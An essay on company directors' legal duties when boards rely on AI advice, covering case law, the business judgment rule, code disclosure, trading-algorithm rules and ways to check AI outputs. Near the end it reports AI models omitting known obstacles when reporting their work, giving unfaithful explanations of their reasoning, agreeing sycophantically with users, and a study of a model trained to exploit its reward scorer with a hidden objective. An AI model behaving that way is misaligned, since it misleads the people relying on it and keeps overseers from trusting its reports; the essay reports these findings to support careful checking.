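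Fasken's *AI in the Boardroom* (2026) quotes him as saying that using AI summaries "as a substitute for the careful reading and interrogation of board materials" would call for caution, because badly used AI may increase a director's legal exposure. He also saw "considerable potential" for AI to help directors do their job. In his view, technology "may assist comprehension, but it cannot displace judgment". He thought boards should adopt formal policies on AI instead of tolerating its unofficial use.

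The executives were liable because they failed to inform the board of serious risks and act on them, and the remarks about AI did not affect the outcome. Lawyers call such remarks *obiter dicta*. Later courts may find them persuasive but do not have to follow them.

Some commentary does not make clear which directors won. The Lawyer Mag's *ASIC faults Star Entertainment directors over junket and UnionPay failures* opens by saying that the court found Star's "directors and officers" in breach. This is true of Bekier, who sat on the board as managing director, but it suggests that the whole board lost. Sharry and colleagues describe the directors' complaint about the papers and the judge's criticism of it, but do not mention that these directors won.

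The ruling has a consequence for boards that use AI, though the judge did not spell it out. Star's non-executives escaped liability partly because nothing had alerted them. If an AI tool had read the appendices and flagged Suncity as a danger, they would have had to investigate, because directors may not go on relying on managers once they have cause for suspicion. A board that uses AI to search its papers will find more warnings and have to follow them up. If the AI omits a warning, a director who read only the summary is also in a weak position, because the director should have read the papers that contained it.

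### The business judgment rule

Boards decide under time pressure and with incomplete information, and a judge who knows how a deal ended can easily overrate the warning signs. This is a large part of the justification for the business judgment rule, which protects informed and honest directors even when they used what Langenbucher, borrowing from an American case, calls "simply bad judgment".

In Delaware, courts presume that the directors acted properly, and whoever sues them must prove, for example, that they did not collect appropriate information. German directors have to prove that they met the conditions. Australia has put the rule into a statute, which protects directors who:

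- make the judgment in good faith and for a proper purpose;
- have no material personal interest in the matter;
- inform themselves as far as they reasonably believe to be appropriate;
- rationally believe that the judgment is in the company's best interests.

Bell thinks it "extremely doubtful" that directors who simply adopt an AI's recommendation could meet these conditions. Australian courts require directors to have turned their minds to the question and made a conscious decision, with some arguable reasoning behind their belief, even if it isn't convincing. Bell adds that a black-box AI, where nobody can follow how it reached its answer, may make the defence harder to use.

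But the reasoning has to be the director's own. Suppose a Tarnbrook director says, "The model predicts savings of £4 million a year. Its predictions for our last three purchases were close, and this deal would still be profitable with half those savings." The director has reasons for the decision but doesn't know how the model arrived at £4 million. Legal scholars disagree about whether such reasons are enough.

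### Langenbucher's case for allowing black-box AI

Langenbucher argues that they can be. She starts from a bargain she finds in both Delaware and German law. Directors must *own* their decisions, which means making them and answering for them. In return, they are *trusted* with business judgments, and the law keeps judges from interfering.

Her next premise is that directors can own a decision without understanding every tool that contributed to it. Few directors could explain how a satnav or a search engine works, yet nobody says they give up their judgment by using one. The board still makes the overall judgment, and the tool's output is one element of it. She is therefore concerned with how directors fit the AI's answer into their decision.

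She then points out that boards constantly deal with *known unknowns*, things they know they cannot be sure of, such as how customers will react if a bank closes branches. An AI's prediction can be another. Her example is a drug company deciding whether to invest in research based on protein structures suggested by AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein-prediction system. The board needs to know how reliable the structures are, whether scientists can test them and what the tests would cost, so that it can weigh the possible profit against the cost of being wrong. It has little use for an account of how AlphaFold found them.

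The argument does not extend to the duty to obey the law. Suppose a bank uses a black-box model to decide who gets a loan and blocks it from using the applicant's sex. The model may still infer sex from first names and treat women worse. The bank's directors cannot treat illegal discrimination as a business risk to weigh against expected profit. The bank may use the model if courts decide that blocking the forbidden data is enough, but a stricter reading of the law may make a black box unlawful for this purpose.

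Langenbucher combines the two ideas in a *control matrix*, which shows how closely a court should examine a decision. One axis is trust, which is high for business judgments and low for matters such as legal compliance. The other is ownership, which falls as the board relies more on outside help. Three of the examples below are hers, and the fourth is Tarnbrook's takeover.

| | High ownership: AI plays a limited or explainable part | Low ownership: the decision rests mainly on AI |
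|---|---|---|
| **High trust: business judgment** | Light review: investing in research after seeing AlphaFold's results | Closer review: Tarnbrook buys its competitor mainly because a model predicts large savings |
| **Low trust: legal compliance** | Closer review: lending with an explainable model and a short list of known data | Strictest review: automated lending by a black-box model |

A single board decision can belong in several squares. How much Tarnbrook should pay is a business judgment, but whether its articles allow it to borrow £48 million is a legal question. An opaque forecast might be acceptable for the price, but the borrowing question needs an answer that somebody can check against the articles.

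The matrix is more useful for sorting decisions than for telling directors what to do, and Langenbucher leaves the detailed duties to later research. Her AlphaFold example is favourable because scientists can test a protein structure in a laboratory before the company spends much more money, whereas Tarnbrook can't test the predicted savings without buying the competitor. She also has in mind AI that makes predictions. A language model that recommends the takeover and argues for it does more of the directors' own work, so it should count for more on the ownership axis.

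### Montagnani and Passador's doubts about deference

Montagnani and Passador (2026), in *Fiduciary Duties and Business Judgment Rule 2.0 in the EU AI Act*, agree that directors may use AI and that the business judgment rule should remain. They disagree about how well the reasons for the rule apply when the AI's advice is opaque.

Their first premise is that judges defer to directors because directors are the main people making the company's decisions. Directors have the information, they understand the context, and the law gives them the choice. The second is that AI now shapes many of these decisions in ways that directors neither understand nor seriously question. Judges therefore have less reason to defer, because there is less human judgment to defer to. A court that protects such a decision may be protecting directors who have abdicated their judgment.

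Langenbucher could accept the first premise, since it resembles her idea of ownership, but she would resist the second as a general claim. In her AlphaFold case the directors do not understand the system either, yet the decision to invest is entirely theirs. To establish that opaque advice displaces the directors' judgment, Montagnani and Passador need to show more than its opacity. A board can question a forecast rigorously without seeing inside the model, by testing the model on past deals or asking what would happen if the forecast were wrong.

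The first premise is also incomplete. Courts defer to boards partly because judges are not good at running companies. Bell cites a 1989 Delaware judgment in the *RJR Nabisco* litigation, which held that how much information a board needs is itself a business judgment that courts are poorly equipped to make. This reason for deference applies however opaque the advice is, because a director's failure to understand a model doesn't make a judge any better at valuing a takeover target.

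Montagnani and Passador are more convincing when they compare AI with human advisers who have conflicts of interest. In the *Del Monte* case (2011), a Delaware court faulted directors for relying on conflicted financial advisers without questioning them properly. Montagnani and Passador expect courts to demand similar diligence over AI from outside vendors, whose commercial interests may differ from the company's. Langenbucher also accepts that the rules on expert advice assume a human with incentives, whom directors can question.

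The two sides differ most over what directors should have to show. Langenbucher thinks this depends on the decision, and that directors need to show little for a pure business judgment. Montagnani and Passador would make deference depend on evidence that the board really supervised the system. This could include records of the discussion, a procedure for handling strange outputs and a note of when directors disagreed with the AI. They also warn that the EU AI Act's paperwork could turn oversight into a ritual, with documents replacing thought. Their own remedy carries the same risk, because a company secretary could produce a tidy record for a board that had barely deliberated, and might well use AI to write it.

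Langenbucher has the better argument for predictions that a board can test, because a good track record gives directors a reason to trust a forecast they cannot explain. Montagnani and Passador's doubts carry more weight for one-off strategic advice, where there is no track record and directors have only the AI's stated reasons to assess. Much of what reaches a board is of this kind. A board that wants the rule's protection for such a decision should be able to give reasons that make sense without the AI's recommendation.

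### Could directors have a duty to consult AI?

Delaware law expects directors to consider all material information "reasonably available to them", which gives some support to Möslein's argument that they may eventually have to consult AI. Bell quotes the legal scholar Patrick O'Malley, who expects courts to increasingly ask whether the board used every generative AI tool that could have added value.

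A German precedent seems to point the same way. In 2008 the Federal Court of Justice ruled that managers must exhaust all available sources of factual and legal information, according to KPMG Law's *Business Judgement Rule in the use of AI*. Taken literally, that duty would cover nearly any AI tool on the market. But Langenbucher reports that many scholars reject such a strict standard, because shareholders accept that a board short of time will gather only the material facts.

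Bell thinks directors who want the rule's protection may increasingly benefit from asking whether they have consulted suitable AI, especially when a decision involves large volumes of data. In his view, a board needs enough reliable information to decide, but he rejects the idea that it must search the whole "universe" of digital information.

A takeover could be one of the exceptional, data-heavy cases in which German scholars already see a duty to use AI. If Tarnbrook's target has 10,000 customer contracts and signing is a week away, lawyers can read only a sample, but software can search them all for clauses that let customers leave after a takeover. A board that skipped the search to save a small fee would have trouble defending itself if half the customers then left. It is much harder to argue that directors must ask a chatbot whether the takeover is a good idea.

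Zhao, in *Artificial Intelligence and Corporate Decisions*, would go further and create a duty now for boards to use AI to suggest options and to disclose how they responded. In Zhao's process, the AI discards unsuitable options and gives the board a shortlist. The directors then choose, with or without more help from the AI, and decide for themselves how far to rely on it. Zhao admits that gathering and maintaining the data could be expensive and that directors might rely on the AI too much and lose their skills.

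The shortlist is a bigger problem for independent judgment than Zhao acknowledges. If the AI discards a joint venture with the competitor, Tarnbrook's directors may choose freely among the remaining options without knowing that the joint venture was one. They would keep more control if the AI could add options to the managers' list but not remove any, or if they could at least see what it had removed and why.

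Disclosure would make it harder for a board to ignore good advice, and it would give shareholders some evidence of whether the directors were thinking for themselves. But it could also push directors towards agreeing with the AI. If they reject a warning and the deal goes badly, anyone suing them will have the warning in writing. If they follow bad advice, they can at least say they did what the system recommended. A disclosure rule would therefore need to require directors to give reasons for accepting the AI's suggestions as well as for rejecting them.

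## Inspecting source code and the logic of the system

Directors who want to understand how an AI system reaches its advice might start with its source code, the instructions that programmers wrote for it. In some programs the code contains all of the reasoning, so a careful reader can predict every answer. But in a system that relies on a language model, the code mostly passes text to the model and back, so directors would learn very little about the advice from reading it.

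### Two programs that assess a takeover

Suppose Tarnbrook's finance team writes a small program to score takeovers for risk:

```
points = 0
if borrowing > 1.5 * capital_and_reserves:
    points = points + 3
if largest_customer_share > 0.25:
    points = points + 2
if target_profit < 0:
    points = points + 2

if points >= 4:
    print("High risk")
else:
    print("Acceptable risk")
```

A director with no training could follow this in a few minutes. The new loan would take Tarnbrook's borrowing to £48 million, which is more than one and a half times its £30 million of capital and reserves, so the deal scores three points. If the competitor is profitable and no customer accounts for more than a quarter of its sales, the total stays at three and the program prints "Acceptable risk".

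Reading the code also shows that debt can never add more than three points, a flaw that this one result would not reveal. The program would therefore approve a profitable target with many customers even if Tarnbrook borrowed ten times its capital to buy it. Once the directors know this, they can have someone change the rule and can tell exactly what the change will do.

An advisory AI that uses a language model can have even shorter code:

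```
model = connect("vendor-model-4")
instructions = read("system_prompt.txt")
passages = search(board_papers, question, limit=5)
answer = model.generate(instructions + passages + question)
print(answer)
```

These lines only gather the system prompt, five passages and the question for the model, and contain no rule about debt. Whether the answer treats £48 million of borrowing as alarming or ordinary depends on the model's weights and the text it receives. Tarnbrook could switch to a much more cautious model by changing only one name in the first line of the code.

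This code is still worth checking. The limit of five means that if the loan's repayment terms come sixth in the search results, the model never receives them, however good it is. A programmer could also check whether the search respects each director's access rights and whether the system keeps a log (this version doesn't). An IT specialist can find and fix faults like these.

Access to the weights would not make the model readable, because the weights are unlabelled numbers and nobody can look up the one that determines how the model advises on debt. Some developers publish their weights, and a company that runs such a model on its own machines can confirm that the file has not changed. For an advisory AI of this kind, "monitoring the source code" can only mean monitoring the software around the model, so the board needs other ways to supervise the model itself.

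### How much directors need to understand

Möslein thinks directors do not have to understand every detail of the code, but should at least understand the "technical guidelines" that drive the machine. For the scoring program, those are the three dangers, the points for each and the threshold. The nearest equivalent for a language model is the system prompt, together with the rules for choosing documents. Directors can easily read a system prompt because it is written in ordinary language, but it is a weaker kind of guideline, because a model will only usually follow an instruction to mention debt in every answer, whereas the scoring program adds its three points every time.

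Möslein also predicted that if machines served as directors themselves, the law would rely less on judging directors' conduct afterwards and more on checking algorithms in advance, because anyone could analyse a machine's code to foresee whether it would obey the rules. A company might, for instance, have to show that a machine's code ensured lawful behaviour before appointing it. The rules on directors' behaviour would then effectively be written in software rather than in statutes.

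Möslein saw a problem with who would do the checking. Shareholders, nomination committees, supervisory boards and specialist company courts all lack the technical knowledge. State agencies could acquire it, but he feared that state control of the algorithms would threaten companies' freedom to run their own affairs and take business risks.

The prediction depends on being able to foresee a system's behaviour from its code. That is realistic for the scoring program but not for a language model. Language models did not exist in their present form when he wrote in 2017. The law has moved partly in his direction, since the EU AI Act regulates the design of high-risk systems before anyone uses them. But courts still judge what directors did, as in the Federal Court of Australia's decision in *Bekier*.

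Kindylidi (2020), in *Smart Companies*, takes nearly the opposite view of advisory systems, arguing that a board cannot monitor an AI's decisions in advance because its users cannot identify the information and steps that lead to a given answer. Making directors trace each answer would also waste the time that the AI was supposed to save. They should instead judge each suggestion when it arrives, using their own experience to decide whether it makes business sense and complies with the law. Directors breach their duty of care if they don't reasonably check that a suggestion is lawful.

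Kindylidi is right that directors can't trace a language model's answer through its weights, but they can still test a tool before relying on it. Checking the tool in advance and judging its advice later catch different problems. Someone checking the code would find the five-passage limit before it did any harm, but only a director reading the advice would notice that it didn't account for a strike at the competitor's main factory.

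### The debate over disclosing source code

In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2016), Scherer proposed an American agency to certify AI systems as safe. Developers who wanted a certificate would have to give the agency their complete source code, a description of the hardware and software on which they had tested the system, the test results, and anything else relevant to safety. The agency would then run its own tests.

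Certification would be voluntary, but developers would have a strong reason to seek it. People harmed by a certified system would have to prove negligence, whereas people harmed by an uncertified one could claim without proving fault and recover the full amount from any company that developed, sold or operated it. Scherer also mentions an alternative, "AI sunshine laws", which would make companies publish their code so that the public could look for dangers, much as Wikipedia's readers find errors.

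Kindylidi responds that companies should keep their source code secret and disclose more useful information: that the board uses AI, the system's goals, the kinds of decision it is used for, and the safeguards against malfunction. She argues that the code is a valuable asset, and that modern AI is so complex that tracing a decision back through the system is impractical or even impossible anyway.

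Tarnbrook's shareholders would indeed learn more from a statement that the board uses AI to look for risks in acquisitions, and that the finance team checks every figure, than from five lines of code. But her first objection is weaker against Scherer's main proposal than against a sunshine law, because an agency could examine the code without publishing it. Shareholders would also need test results as well as disclosed goals, because a company can write "put long-term solvency before short-term profit" into a system prompt and truthfully disclose it without establishing that the model's advice reflects that priority.

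*Accountable Algorithms*, by a group of computer scientists and lawyers (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017), makes the most detailed case against relying on published code. It deals mainly with decisions that affect individuals, such as tax audits and visas. It argues that disclosure is often insufficient because most people can't read code, and even experts often struggle to predict what a program will do from reading it. With machine learning, the code shows only how the system learned, not the rule it arrived at. If the system keeps changing, the published version may be out of date before anyone has analysed it.

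Disclosure also doesn't establish whether the organisation used the published system as it describes. Kroll and colleagues point out that where a program makes random choices, someone can run it repeatedly until it produces the result they want. The same is possible with language models, because their answers vary. Tarnbrook's managers could ask for an assessment of the takeover ten times and put only the most favourable answer in the board pack. The code itself would have no fault, so directors would discover this only if the system logged all ten attempts and someone checked the log.

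They also argue that disclosure is often unnecessary, because an organisation can prove some facts about its system without revealing it. One method is a *cryptographic commitment*, which is like putting a document in a sealed envelope and giving it to someone else. Tarnbrook could use it as follows:

1. Before the managers run the assessment, the company secretary uses software to combine the system prompt, the question and the model's version number with a secret key. This produces a short string of characters.
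2. The secretary gives the string to the auditor, who cannot work out the contents from it.
3. If a dispute arises later, the secretary hands over the documents and the key. The auditor repeats the calculation and checks that it gives the same string.

If anyone had altered the prompt in the meantime, the strings would not match. The method proves that the prompt stayed the same, but not that it was good or that the managers used it only once. Kroll and colleagues say their techniques can show that an organisation applied the same rules consistently, which they call *procedural regularity*, but not that the rules were good.

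Kindylidi adapts the idea for boards by suggesting that an AI could issue an encrypted statement with each decision, confirming that it had followed the laws in its program. The board would hold the key and could publish the statement later. This could work for software that applies fixed legal rules. A language model has no such rules in its code, so the statement could record which model and documents Tarnbrook used but could not confirm that the advice was lawful.

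Another of her suggestions is *software verification*, a technique from aviation for proving mathematically that a program has certain properties. It suits the ordinary software around the model. A specialist might prove that the access check never shows executives a paper about their own pay, but has no comparable way to prove that the model will never misstate a loan term.

There are good reasons to keep some details from the public. If Tarnbrook published its scoring program, a seller could arrange its accounts to fall just under each threshold. But Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, warn that concerns about trade secrets and gaming can hide self-serving behaviour by whoever controls the algorithm. They propose a test for when that person should have to disclose information despite these concerns.

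Boards should be alert to the risk that vendors and managers use secrecy to hide problems. A vendor may invoke trade secrets because its testing was poor, and managers who refuse to show directors the system prompt may have written it to favour their own proposals. The arguments for withholding code from competitors and the public are much weaker for directors, who already have a duty to keep the company's information confidential.

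A model's complexity does not justify withholding everything about it. Cofone and Strandburg note that some kinds of disclosure are possible even for an inscrutable algorithm. In *Beyond Algorithmic Disclosure for AI*, Yoo (2024) calls for information on the source, scope and quality of the training data, and on the tests the developer ran before release. A board can use this information even if its members cannot read code.

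### The rules for trading algorithms

Financial regulators have had to supervise automated decisions for years, and Kindylidi, like Möslein, takes the German rules on algorithmic trading as a model for boards. The EU-wide rules, in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589*, are more detailed. They apply to investment firms whose software decides details such as the timing, price or size of an order.

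The regulation divides the necessary understanding among several people. A firm's compliance staff must have at least a general understanding of how its algorithms work and stay in continuous contact with colleagues who know the technical details. Risk and compliance staff must also have enough authority to challenge the people who run the algorithms. The regulation does not require anyone to publish the code or senior managers to read it. Tarnbrook could copy this by ensuring that the company secretary understands in general how the advisory AI works, has a named IT specialist to consult, and has the authority to question managers about how they use it.

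A firm must test a trading algorithm, or a substantial update to one, separately from its live systems before putting it into use. A person chosen by senior management must then approve it. The firm records every important change to the software, including what changed, when, who made the change and who approved it. It also limits how much the algorithm may trade and must be able to cancel all its outstanding orders at once.

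After launch, the firm's risk managers review the algorithms every year and write a report, which the internal auditors examine and senior management approves. The firm must also show that its systems could handle twice the highest volume of messages and trades from the previous six months.

Firms remain fully responsible for software they buy. In February 2026 ESMA, the EU's financial markets regulator, published non-binding guidance on this, intended to reduce differences in how national authorities supervise trading algorithms (ESMA, 2026). Under the guidance, contracts should let the firm see data, test documents and records, and suspend the algorithm without the vendor's consent. ESMA says that changes such as retraining a machine-learning component should normally prompt new tests, and warns that many small adjustments can add up to a large one. According to Linklaters' *MiFID II ESMA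 issues supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading*, firms should also be able to explain how AI affects their algorithms' decisions.

The rules on algorithmic trading do not cover the trading equivalent of an advisory AI. ESMA does not count it as algorithmic trading if software only tells a trader about an opportunity and the trader places the order without an algorithm. The European Commission similarly exempts investment algorithms from the testing rules if people carry out the resulting orders by hand.

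These exemptions exist because the rules are meant mainly to protect markets from floods of faulty orders, not firms from bad investments. An algorithm that trades in an orderly way could pass every test and still steadily lose money. A board cares most about whether the advice is good, and the trading rules offer little help with that.

The tests also suit trading better than board work. A firm can test a trading system by doubling its usual number of orders, but an advisory AI that answers twenty questions before a meeting won't fail because of volume. An emergency stop is also less useful for board work, because it can cancel an order but can't make a director forget a confident recommendation.

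ESMA takes a strict view of human approval that boards could usefully adopt. It considers firms to be engaged in algorithmic trading when an algorithm has already set the price, timing or quantity of an order, although some firms argue that they are not because a trader must authorise each order. By the same reasoning, if a model proposes £28 million as the price for the competitor and Tarnbrook's directors simply approve it, their vote does not show that they chose the price.

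### What a board can inspect in a bought-in tool

Most boards will buy or subscribe to their AI tool, so they will rarely, if ever, see the vendor's source code. They can still ask for much other evidence, including the *system card*, in which the model's developer describes its tests and known risks, and *assurance reports*, in which an independent auditor assesses the vendor's controls.

| What to ask for | What it shows | What it leaves out |
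|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The standing instructions, such as which risks to cover and how long an answer may be | Whether the model follows them, and any hidden instructions from the model's developer |
| Document sources | Which papers the tool can search and how current they are | Which passages it used for a particular answer, unless the logs record them |
| Access settings | Which users can open which papers | Whether the software enforces the settings correctly |
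| Model version and change notices | When the model changed, so that the company can repeat its tests | How the change affects advice on the company's own questions |
| System card | The developer's test results, known weaknesses and safety measures | How the model performs inside the vendor's product, with the company's papers |
| Independent assurance report | Whether the vendor's controls worked, for example on security and software updates | Usually, whether the advice is any good |
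| Contractual audit rights | Records and test results that the vendor does not publish | Anything that the vendor cannot get from the model's developer |

The system prompt is the easiest item to check and one of the most informative. If Tarnbrook's contains the line "present management's proposals constructively", the directors have reason to distrust the tool's favourable advice on the takeover. They should ask for the complete text, because the vendor may have added its own instructions to Tarnbrook's. They should also ask who can change the prompt, since their approval is of little use if a manager can rewrite it afterwards.

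Change notices are most useful if they arrive early. With two weeks' notice, Tarnbrook can put its test questions to the old and new versions and compare the answers before the next meeting. If a vendor won't identify the model at all, Tarnbrook can't tell when its tests are out of date, which is a good reason to choose another vendor.

System cards are useful for ruling a model out. If the developer admits that the model often invents figures when a document is missing, Tarnbrook should not use it without a way to detect missing documents. A good result is less informative, because the developer tested the model on its own questions, chose what to publish and has a commercial interest in the outcome. The tests probably did not include a 200-page board pack with a loan agreement in the appendix.

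Assurance reports are easy to misread. A common type, called SOC 2, gives an accountant's opinion on a technology company's controls over areas such as security and confidentiality. Some of these reports assess only whether the controls were suitably designed on a given date, while others also assess whether they worked over a period of months. A director should check which type the vendor has, which products it covers and what exceptions the accountant found. Even an excellent report may cover only who can access the system, and not whether the model interprets loan agreements correctly.

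Audit rights could fill some of these gaps. ESMA's advice to investment firms is a reasonable starting point for a contract, covering access to data, test documents and records, and the power to suspend the tool. But a company of Tarnbrook's size may lack the bargaining power to get all of this. The vendor may also rent its model from a large developer, and it can't give Tarnbrook a right to inspect the model unless it has that right itself. Tarnbrook should ask which company supplies the model and what that company has agreed to disclose.

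A company can learn little about the code or logic of a public chatbot beyond what a published system card discloses. Since most of the Norwegian directors who use AI use public services, boards may first have to move directors to a tool the company has chosen.

### Can the model explain itself?

None of these documents explains why the model gave a particular answer. A director can ask the model for its reasons, and many models also write out their reasoning before they answer. But this written reasoning is more text that the model generated, and it may omit what produced the answer.

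In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, tested whether a model's written reasoning reveals what influenced its answer. They gave two models multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with one, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, evidently because of the hint, the researchers checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. In the other cases, the models usually gave other grounds for the answer.

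The unfaithful explanations also tended to be longer than the faithful ones, so a director should not take length as a sign of openness. The percentages are for two models from early 2025 and may be quite different for current ones. The experiment used planted hints rather than board papers, but most board papers contain a natural hint because they open with management's recommendation. If Tarnbrook's AI supports the takeover and gives five reasons, its support may still be due mainly to the managers' first sentence, "We recommend that the board approve this acquisition."

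*Interpretability* research studies a model's internal calculations directly. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), another Anthropic team traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the model estimated the rough size of the total while another worked out the last digit, and together they gave the correct answer, 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the method taught in school, adding the units and carrying the one, which was not the method it had used.

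This kind of tracing can therefore catch a false explanation, but it is far from a routine audit tool. The team got a satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts it tried. Anthropic reported at the time that a person needed several hours to understand one trace, even for a prompt of a few dozen words. Newer methods may be faster, but a board pack is far longer than those prompts.

Interpretability may be more useful for finding a model's general tendencies than for explaining a single piece of advice. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Anthropic researchers trained a model to exploit known errors in the automated system that scored its answers. They then asked four teams, who did not know about this objective, to investigate the model. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data all discovered the objective, partly with interpretability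 methods. The fourth team could only put questions to the model, as an ordinary customer can, and did not find it.

The experiment was small, and the researchers had planted something for the teams to find. Still, it suggests that access makes a large difference, which agrees with Kroll and colleagues' view that testing a system purely from the outside is the weakest way to examine it. Tarnbrook's auditor will normally be in the fourth team's position, because developers of commercial models rarely let customers see the weights or training data. To find a hidden bias in the model itself, the board has to depend largely on the developer's own investigations and on any outside experts the developer lets in.

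Directors can still use a model's explanation if they treat it as an argument and not as a record of how the model reached its answer. If the AI cites the loyalty of the competitor's customers as a reason for the takeover, the directors can check whether those customers are loyal. If they are, the reason is a good one. To test whether management's recommendation influenced the answer, the company secretary can delete it from the paper and ask the question again several times. If the AI no longer supports the takeover, the directors have evidence of that influence, which they could not have obtained from the source code or the model's explanation.

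## Checking the outputs

Nobody can trace a piece of advice back through a model's weights, so directors have to judge it mainly by checking the answer. A careful reader can see some faults in the text, but most appear only when somebody compares the answer with the board papers or asks the question again.

### Six ways advice can fail

| Failure | Example from Tarnbrook's takeover | Can a director detect it from the answer alone? |
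|---|---|---|
| Invented fact | The AI states that the competitor renewed its largest contract in March, which no paper mentions | Only if the director happens to know better |
| Wrong figure | The loan's interest rate appears as 5.8% instead of 8.5% | Sometimes, if the figures contradict one another |
| Omission | The answer leaves out the lender's right to demand early repayment if profits fall | No, unless the director already expects to find the point there |
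| Mistaken framing | The director asks whether to buy, and the AI compares ways of paying | Usually |
| Undue agreement | The AI favours the deal because the director's question did | No |
| Inconsistency | The AI calls the debt manageable on Monday and dangerous on Tuesday | No, because it takes at least two answers |

If the AI adds Tarnbrook's £20 million of debt to the new £28 million and gets £45 million, a director can correct it immediately. But a director could miss an interest rate of 5.8% given as 8.5%, or the reverse, because both look reasonable, and on a £28 million loan the difference is £756,000 a year. Invented facts are no easier to catch, since a model's false sentences are usually worded as confidently as its true ones.

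Researchers call an AI's undue agreement with its user *sycophancy*. A director who asks whether there is any good reason not to approve "this excellent deal" may get a few mild objections and a recommendation to go ahead. The recommendation looks like independent support, although the opinion came from the director.

Directors are best placed to catch mistaken framing, because they know what they have to decide. They should look for it early, since an answer to the wrong question can pass every fact check. The AI might correctly conclude that the price is fair when the board's main worry is whether Tarnbrook could survive a bad year with £48 million of debt.

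The plausibility check that German courts expect of directors will catch bad framing and contradictory figures. But the courts developed it for human experts, who, unlike AI systems, rarely give different answers when asked the same question twice.

### How reliable current models are

The best models seldom get an easy question wrong, but they are less dependable when they have to be right every time. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), at Google and Google DeepMind, measured the difference in *Humanity's First Exam*. They repeatedly gave 18 models 544 questions that ordinary people can answer easily, such as how many of the coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants.

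The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. The same five averaged 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across repeated tries and close variants. With several tries they could solve every group of questions, so the problem was inconsistency rather than lack of ability. Across all 18 models, the gap between what a model could do and what it did consistently ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points. The sample included the cheaper, faster models that companies sell alongside their best ones, so a director should know which model a subscription provides.

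These figures understate how well models answer easy questions, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one of five models got wrong in May or June 2026. Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* also reports significant progress on the test over six months.

Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving the models more time to reason helped much less with pictures than with text. *HumanSightBench* (2026) also found consistent weaknesses, using 2,876 short visual questions that are easy for people, including counting objects and reading text in images. Board packs are full of charts, scanned contracts and organisation diagrams, so a director should be more suspicious of a figure that the AI read off a bar chart than of one it copied from a paragraph.

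The wording of a question matters too. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) tested about 20 models on the same questions in several wordings. The table gives the result for the median model on three well-known tests.

| Test | Right in the original wording | Right in every wording |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K: school mathematics problems | 94% | 78% |
| MMLU: multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects | 71% | 46% |
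| TruthfulQA: questions that invite common misconceptions | 49% | 19% |

Of the mathematics problems that the median model got wrong at first, it solved 64% in at least one other wording. Leading models score far above 71% on MMLU, so the sample evidently contained many weaker ones. The best models' answers probably depend less on wording.

The closest test to board work is AA-AnalystAgent, in which a model must find and combine figures from real spreadsheets and reports. One task asks how much California's public health insurance programme spent on medical transport. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). It is one of the strongest models available, and it got more than a third of the questions wrong at least once.

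A model's report on its work can also leave out obstacles that blocked part of it, such as a missing file. OpenAI reported in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) that its two new models left out such obstacles more often than GPT-6 Astra in two tests, though they scored about the same as the older model on most other alignment tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers the problem under the heading "Blocker Deception". In its summary, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI describes both models as "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work".

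OpenAI had a similar problem two months earlier. It cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra partly because the model was less honest than GPT-6 Astra about which steps it had taken or skipped, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI cancels its advanced model launch, then heads to lunch with Trump* (2026).

At Tarnbrook, this kind of omission could be serious. Suppose the loan agreement fails to upload and the AI assesses the debt from the managers' two-paragraph description of it. The answer may look complete, and no director could tell from reading it that the AI had never opened the agreement. OpenAI says that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce these omissions. Tarnbrook could try something similar by adding a line to its system prompt telling the AI to list every file it opened and every file it could not find. Somebody should still compare the list with the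 logs, because the model also writes the list and could make mistakes in it.

Vendors publish overall rates of invented or false statements, but a board can't safely apply them to its own papers. The published rates can also change. On the day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, the model's published hallucination rate fell from 4.2% to 2%, and later returned to 4.2%, as Fortune (2026) found by comparing archived copies of the page. The rate for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol went from 12.2% to 9.4% and back.

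### A checking procedure

A company can get a better estimate by testing the AI on past decisions whose results it knows. For each decision, Tarnbrook could ask two people who remember it to list the points that turned out to matter, before they see the AI's output. It could then count how many of those points the AI left out, since omissions are otherwise very hard to measure.

The trial should include some proposals that went well, because a tool that warns against every proposal would appear accurate if tested only on failures. Good decisions sometimes turn out badly through bad luck, so it is fairer to judge the AI against what the papers showed at the time than against the result. In one run, Tarnbrook should remove an important file on purpose and see whether the AI mentions that the file is missing.

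When the AI advises on a live decision, somebody should trace its claims to the board pack. The AI can give a document and page number for each claim, but it may have invented the reference or chosen a page on the right subject that supports only a weaker claim. "Management expects most customers to stay" can easily become "customers will stay". The checker has to open the page and read the sentences around the one the AI relied on. A match shows only that the AI reported the paper correctly, and the managers' forecast may itself be too optimistic.

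The next step is to repeat and reword the question. Each attempt should start in a new conversation, because otherwise the model receives its earlier answer along with the question and may repeat it. Tarnbrook might ask three times for the main risks of the deal, then twice more in other words, such as "What about this acquisition could do the company most harm?" It should fix the number of attempts beforehand and keep all the answers, so that nobody can pick the answer they prefer.

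If directors ask an AI tool the same question five times and only one answer mentions the lender's right to early repayment, they should check the loan agreement. Going with the majority would discard the one useful answer. Five matching answers don't prove much either, because a tool that searches last year's loan agreement will give the same wrong interest rate every time.

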